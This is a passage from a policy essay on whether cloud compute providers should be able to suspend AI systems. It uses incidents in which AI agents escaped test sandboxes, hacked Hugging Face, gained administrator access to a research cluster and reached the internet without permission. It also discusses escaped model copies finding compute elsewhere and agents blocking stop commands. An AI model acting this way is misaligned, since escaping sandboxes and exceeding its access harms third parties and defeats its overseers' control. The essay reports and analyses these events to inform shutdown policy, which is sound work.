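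The narrow options require more information. To disconnect the right chip, the provider must know where the agent is running, and large models are spread over many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that a very capable system cannot be shut off at any single point. A provider that knows only which customer is involved can close the account, but if it knows only the building, it would have to shut down everything there, including unrelated customers' work.

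Before anyone orders a shutdown, Feldgoise and colleagues want to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. They also ask how to verify that the action worked. A provider could answer that last question only in part, because activity on its machines could stop either because the agent had stopped or because it had moved to another host.

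Unlike an electricity company, a compute provider can switch off the servers from inside, so backup power is no obstacle unless the agent has taken control of the provider's own systems. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

### Machines beyond the provider's reach

Developers that run on their own company's chips have no separate provider to stop them. Google's and Meta's labs probably mostly run this way. xAI was in a similar position before SpaceX acquired it because, according to Epoch AI, it owned most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several providers, so if one cut off a model, it could keep running at another.

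Much of the world's AI compute is also outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. An escaped copy of a model would therefore have many places to run. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and their cooperation would cover much of this capacity, but the 29% they don't own would still supply a very large number of eight-chip servers. Some of those servers are in countries where an American order has no force. Downloadable models are even harder to control, because their developers cannot withdraw copies that other people already have.

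The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models can obtain compute for themselves, and found that 2025 models were good at renting servers but failed a simulated identity check for financial services. The open-weight models tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) copied themselves onto servers they had broken into, so they faced no identity check.

### The Hugging Face incident

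In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased research model, when agents running on them gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents communicating without permission and using the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn how significant these signs were, and testing resumed.

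On 9 July, an agent took over a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open to the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the agent's spread through the company's internal systems to a weekend, and OpenAI's timeline puts the first break-in on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted security monitoring, closed the entry points and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

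OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, ten days after the agent took over the Modal sandbox. The company began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the incident at Hugging Face on 20 July. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face had protected itself, but it could not switch off the models at their source.

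The companies that supplied OpenAI's compute could have found and stopped the misbehaving agents, but their usual data would have given them little reason to act. OpenAI was a known customer running many AI agents, as it often does. The most useful evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI could read but a company renting out servers normally could not. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it had at the time to these tests. It later concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

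Modal had a better chance of seeing something unusual. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents launched attacks from the customer's sandbox. Hugging Face described the sandbox as a base for the entire campaign. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said the platform itself was not compromised. The published accounts give no time at which Modal noticed or ended the activity, so it is uncertain whether Modal could have acted sooner. A check on outgoing traffic might have detected the attacks, and Modal could have closed the sandbox without affecting its other customers.

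That would probably have delayed the agents more than it stopped them. They stored data in another account elsewhere and also used several public web services. Hugging Face recorded many thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes, with control of the operation moving from place to place. The model ran at OpenAI throughout. Under H.R. 9917, the government could have ordered OpenAI to stop it, but the bill would probably not have covered Modal.

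Hugging Face's investigation also showed how easily a capable model can run without a cloud-hosted AI service. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own infrastructure. An attacker with enough hardware could do the same.

### Two and a half hours in September

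After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training and introduced new rules. When its monitoring raised one of the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company's eventual aim was a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet, this time from a training sandbox, and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was in the most severe category, they missed the new deadline by about two hours.

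OpenAI then stopped all inference on its most capable models while it strengthened its systems. It was the company's second training pause in less than three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

A compute provider would have struggled to detect the violation before the 12-minute alert. It is normal for cloud customers to send questions to chatbots, and doing so was a violation here only because OpenAI had meant to keep the agent offline. The provider would have needed to know about that restriction and monitor the sandbox's connections for breaches.

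The provider could have been more useful during the two and a half hours that followed. Once OpenAI knew which machines were involved, the provider could probably have disconnected them within minutes of being asked, though neither Stan nor Kahn mentions a request. A developer and its provider could agree in advance that the developer will label the machines used for each risky run, and that the provider will disconnect them if the developer's own stop command fails. The provider would not need to read any code or close the whole account. This would work only after the developer had recognised the problem, so it could have shortened the September incident but would not have helped in July before the alert on the 19th.

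## Should compute providers hold the power to suspend AI systems?

Large cloud companies can already suspend an AI system, because their standard contracts let them cut off almost any customer. People disagree about whether the law should require them to do so, who should decide, and how a customer could get a mistake reversed. Supporters want someone other than the developer to be able to act in an emergency. Critics fear that providers will cut off the wrong customers, monitor the rest too closely, or be used by governments to gain leverage over foreigners. Two cases support some of these fears. Google Cloud wrongly suspended a hosting company in May 2026, and a US sanction put the International Criminal Court's email at risk.

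### What the contracts already allow

Under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend any or all of a customer's services as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". It can also suspend services over possible fraud, unpaid bills or use that might expose Amazon to legal liability. An AI agent that attacked other companies from a rented server would clearly pose a security risk. AWS could suspend the customer even if the customer had not authorised the attack, because the agreement makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, including activity by others.

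AWS can also close an account permanently. It must give 30 days' notice to do this without a reason, but it can act immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". AWS could therefore drop a customer at an official's request, without a court order. Customers normally have 30 days after closure to retrieve their data, but the agreement does not guarantee this when AWS closes an account at a government's request.

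Google Cloud's terms are similar, and its acceptable use policy expressly covers AI agents. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down everything running in a project, the unit in which customers group their servers and data. Owners usually get a chance to fix a violation first, but Google may suspend without warning for an emergency security issue. Google emails the owner instructions for an appeal and answers most appeals within two business days. If the suspension lasts nine months, Google marks the project for deletion.

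### Three ways to assign the decision

A law could leave the decision to providers, require them to suspend customers who break certain rules, or make them carry out orders from a regulator or court.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider may suspend | The provider | The terms of AWS and Google Cloud | It may follow its commercial interests, or do nothing |
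| The provider must suspend when it finds a violation | The provider, using criteria set by law | The proposal by Heim and colleagues to withhold compute until a developer proves it has the required approval | It may have to judge facts that it cannot see |
| The provider must obey an order | A regulator or court | US sanctions | The order may be slow, too broad or politically motivated |

Who holds the power to suspend also affects the customer's rights. If AWS decides on its own to suspend a customer, the customer can usually rely only on its contract, but if the government orders the suspension, the customer may also have constitutional claims. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of possible lawsuits against AI restrictions, concludes that rules requiring government approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away.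 An order to cut off a developer's compute would probably raise similar questions.

Governments can act quickly when they skip steps such as public consultation. For example, according to Lawfare, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have not specified who would use them, what they would shut off, or when using them would be justified. These questions are fairly easy to answer when the problem is a missing licence, because a regulator can check its own records and tell the provider. They are much harder when an agent misbehaves, because the developer has most of the evidence and the agent may have done its damage by the time a regulator has collected it.

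### The case for the host

Heim and colleagues make the provider's ability to act without the developer's cooperation central to their case. This would help if the developer were unreachable or had lost control of its systems. If agents gained administrator access, as OpenAI's did on one research cluster in July 2026, and blocked the developer's stop command, a separate provider that owned the machines might still be able to disconnect them.

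Another advantage is that there are only a few large providers. A regulator could keep an emergency contact at each one and rehearse a shutdown with them, which would be impossible with every company that deploys an agent. But because these few companies host so much of the world's software, a bad decision by one of them can affect millions of people.

Supporters also point out that providers can act gradually and restore access later. The case of Railway, which hosts other people's software, shows how long restoring a service can take.

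### Railway's eight-hour outage

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account without advance notice. *Incident Report*, by Railway employees Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), attributes the suspension to an automated action that affected many accounts and wrongly included Railway's. Railway filed an urgent support ticket and contacted its account manager, and Google restored access seven minutes later.

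But the servers stayed off, and Railway could not read its disks. The last disks came back after almost an hour and a half, and the network took about three hours. Railway then had to restart its services gradually to avoid overloading them. The outage lasted about eight hours.

The outage also affected some customers whose software Railway ran on AWS and on its own machines. Both kept working, but the system that directed visitors to the right machine was hosted on Google Cloud, and once the stored directions expired, nobody could reach the software. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this design and write that Railway will remove the dependency.

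More than three million people used Railway to host around ten million services and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that users could not access their backups during the outage and that one business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. TechRadar linked the suspension to suspicious activity, but InfoQ reported that nothing Railway did had triggered it and that Google had given no public explanation.

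No AI agent was involved, but a provider would use much the same controls to close an account hosting one. Google reversed its decision almost immediately, but Railway's customers still lost most of a night's service. A smaller company with no account manager to call might have waited two business days just for an answer to its appeal.

### Who pays for a mistake

Providers have a financial reason to suspend small customers too readily. AWS doesn't give suspended customers the credits it normally gives for downtime, and it accepts no liability for their lost profits. If AWS leaves a customer's dangerous agent running, people harmed by the agent may sue AWS. Its customer agreement requires the customer to cover such claims, but a small customer may be unable to pay.

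A legal duty to suspend, backed by fines, would increase the pressure. GNI (2024), a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, pointed out that the Department of Commerce's 2024 draft rule on identity checks could have made individual senior managers liable for failures to comply. A manager who could be held personally liable would have little reason to give an unfamiliar customer the benefit of the doubt.

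Providers lose revenue when they cut off customers, which strongly deters them from suspending an AI developer as large as Anthropic. They therefore have an incentive to act quickly against small customers and to hesitate over the developers with the most capable models.

Campaigners for free expression make a related argument about online content. Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content* warns that intervention by infrastructure companies harms the least powerful users most. It opposes both government mandates and voluntary action, with rare exceptions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and 56 other organisations back the campaign. EFF most fears a company taking someone offline "with little or no recourse". Any sensible list of exceptions should cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. The argument is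 stronger against a vague power to suspend "undesirable" AI, a word Heim and colleagues used in one of their examples.

### Hosts that are also competitors

Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. A provider in this position could use a safety concern as an excuse to interrupt a rival, or overlook the same problem in its own model. It could also learn about a rival's work through monitoring. None of the suspensions described here involved such abuse, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the provider would hold most of the records.

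Heim and colleagues concede that new duties could also make it harder for small firms to enter the cloud market, leaving more power with the largest companies. They expect this effect to be limited because their proposal covers only providers that can host very large AI workloads. Rules meant to stop agents would have to cover smaller providers too, since an agent may need only a few chips. Small hosting companies would then need staff to handle alerts and orders at any hour.

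Companies can also use their discretion for political ends. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service without any order from the US government. The US government is also uneasy about such private power. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a national-security memo from the Trump administration states that no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. A provider with a general duty to suspend dangerous AI would need to know whether that duty applied to military customers.

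### Better judgement would require more monitoring

A provider that rents out servers sees little of what an AI system is doing, so it could easily mistake legitimate security testing for an attack. Reading the customer's data would help it judge, but customers pay for confidentiality. AWS, for example, promises not to access customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law.

Providers may see more when they offer a finished model as a service. In Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the security expert Alex Stamos speculated that Amazon normally tests the models it deploys in its cloud. Such tests might reveal a weakness in a model, but not what a customer's agent was doing at a particular moment.

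Passing customer data to the government raises another legal problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued in its comments on Commerce's draft rule (CDT (2024)) that the reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. That law generally requires officials to have a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from a cloud company. It makes an exception for emergencies with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which might cover an agent that was disabling a hospital but probably not one that was stealing money.

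CDT also objected that providers would have to keep a mass of identity data, which would attract hackers and put journalists and dissidents at risk. The trade association CCIA (2024) also raised privacy and security concerns and doubted that the identity checks would work.

Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns a handful of large companies, whose data has less legal protection than individuals' data. This is a good defence of rules for large training runs, but it works less well for agents, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many ordinary customers. However, a provider can suspend an account without reporting its owner to anyone, and it does not need to read any data if the developer has told it which machines to disconnect.

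### Why foreign governments object

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented proposals meant partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. One of them, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how well they are protected from foreign control. Government agencies would have to use services at the higher levels for sensitive work.

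Chavez illustrates the concern with the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. The United States sanctioned Khan over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and he then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this testimony after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely.

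The trigger was a political decision in Washington, unrelated to how Khan used his account. The court apparently had some warning, but an appeal to Microsoft could not have lifted the sanction. The company's part in the decision became clearer only after a correction to Parliament.

American cloud companies have tried to reassure European customers. AWS has set up a European cloud run by EU residents, and Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez thinks such measures can delay a cut-off but not prevent one, because companies must obey US law whatever they promise in their contracts. The same measures could also delay an emergency shutdown of a dangerous agent, unless the European staff had the authority to carry it out themselves.

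If customers move to providers outside the United States, American suspension rules will cover fewer AI systems. CDT warned that foreign customers might choose less secure services, which would increase the risk of abuse. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that American providers could report a customer to the government of the allied country where it is based. Authority over suspension might be divided similarly, with a European regulator deciding cases that involve European customers. That arrangement would not satisfy governments that want to avoid any dependence on American companies.

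### When the cut-off reaches essential services

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch would give attackers a new way to disable banks, power grids and water systems. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Within a year, researchers found a flaw in the device that unauthorised people could exploit.

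The article is about H.R. 9917, which would require companies that operate models to be able to shut them down. The comparison is weaker for compute providers because they can already turn off their own servers, so a law would not have to create a new way to access them. But a remote link that let officials shut down servers directly would create one, and software that automatically suspended accounts on a regulator's signal might too. The Railway outage began with an automated action and involved no attacker.

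Even a shutdown that works as intended can harm people who rely on the system. In June 2026, a US government directive restricted access to two Anthropic models for all foreign nationals, and Chavez recounts that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, according to Transformer, arguing that it had taken useful tools away from defenders while attackers could find similar capabilities elsewhere. A narrower order might have left most legitimate users unaffected.

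### Safeguards against misuse

Chavez proposes rules for when the US government may cut off allies' access to technology, and several of these rules would also suit the suspension of AI systems. The government would have to act for one of a few specified reasons, such as a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. It would also have to name the legal authority it was using, so that nobody could pass off a political decision as a company's own enforcement. These requirements would address much of the concern about the Khan case and make it harder for a provider to invent a safety reason for cutting off a competitor.

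Providers would have to be able to check the grounds for suspending an agent. If a law required that the AI system be pursuing unintended goals, a company that rents out servers could not tell whether that condition was met. The company could recognise a developer's request to stop certain machines, an attack coming from one of its own addresses, or a valid order from a regulator. Limiting suspensions to such triggers would reduce both mistakes and the need to monitor customers. However, some agents would keep running because nobody had yet produced the necessary evidence.

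Chavez would also require notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in narrowly defined emergencies. Providers would have to try milder steps, such as slowing the service, before cutting it off completely, and they would have to keep essential public services running. This would reduce the harm to hospitals and other innocent users. But an agent can do damage with very little compute, so slowing its chips may not help much. Blocking its outgoing connections while leaving the disks intact would often be better, since this could stop an attack, preserve evidence and make it easier to restore service.

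Customers also need a quick way to get mistaken suspensions reversed. Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and correction but set no deadline. After an emergency suspension, a person with the authority to restore service should be available within minutes, as Google's staff were for Railway. Two business days is too long for a company whose product is offline, as are the five days H.R. 9917 would give the government to answer a request for reconsideration. Fast appeals would help most with wrongful suspensions of small customers, but they would not shorten the hours it takes to restart complicated systems.

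Legal protection for providers that act in good faith would make them less afraid to interrupt a large customer in an emergency. But their contracts already protect them from many claims, and blanket immunity would give them even less reason to be careful with small customers. A law could limit the protection to short suspensions that met a defined trigger and were recorded for outside review. It could also protect a provider that investigated an alert promptly and reasonably decided to leave the customer running.
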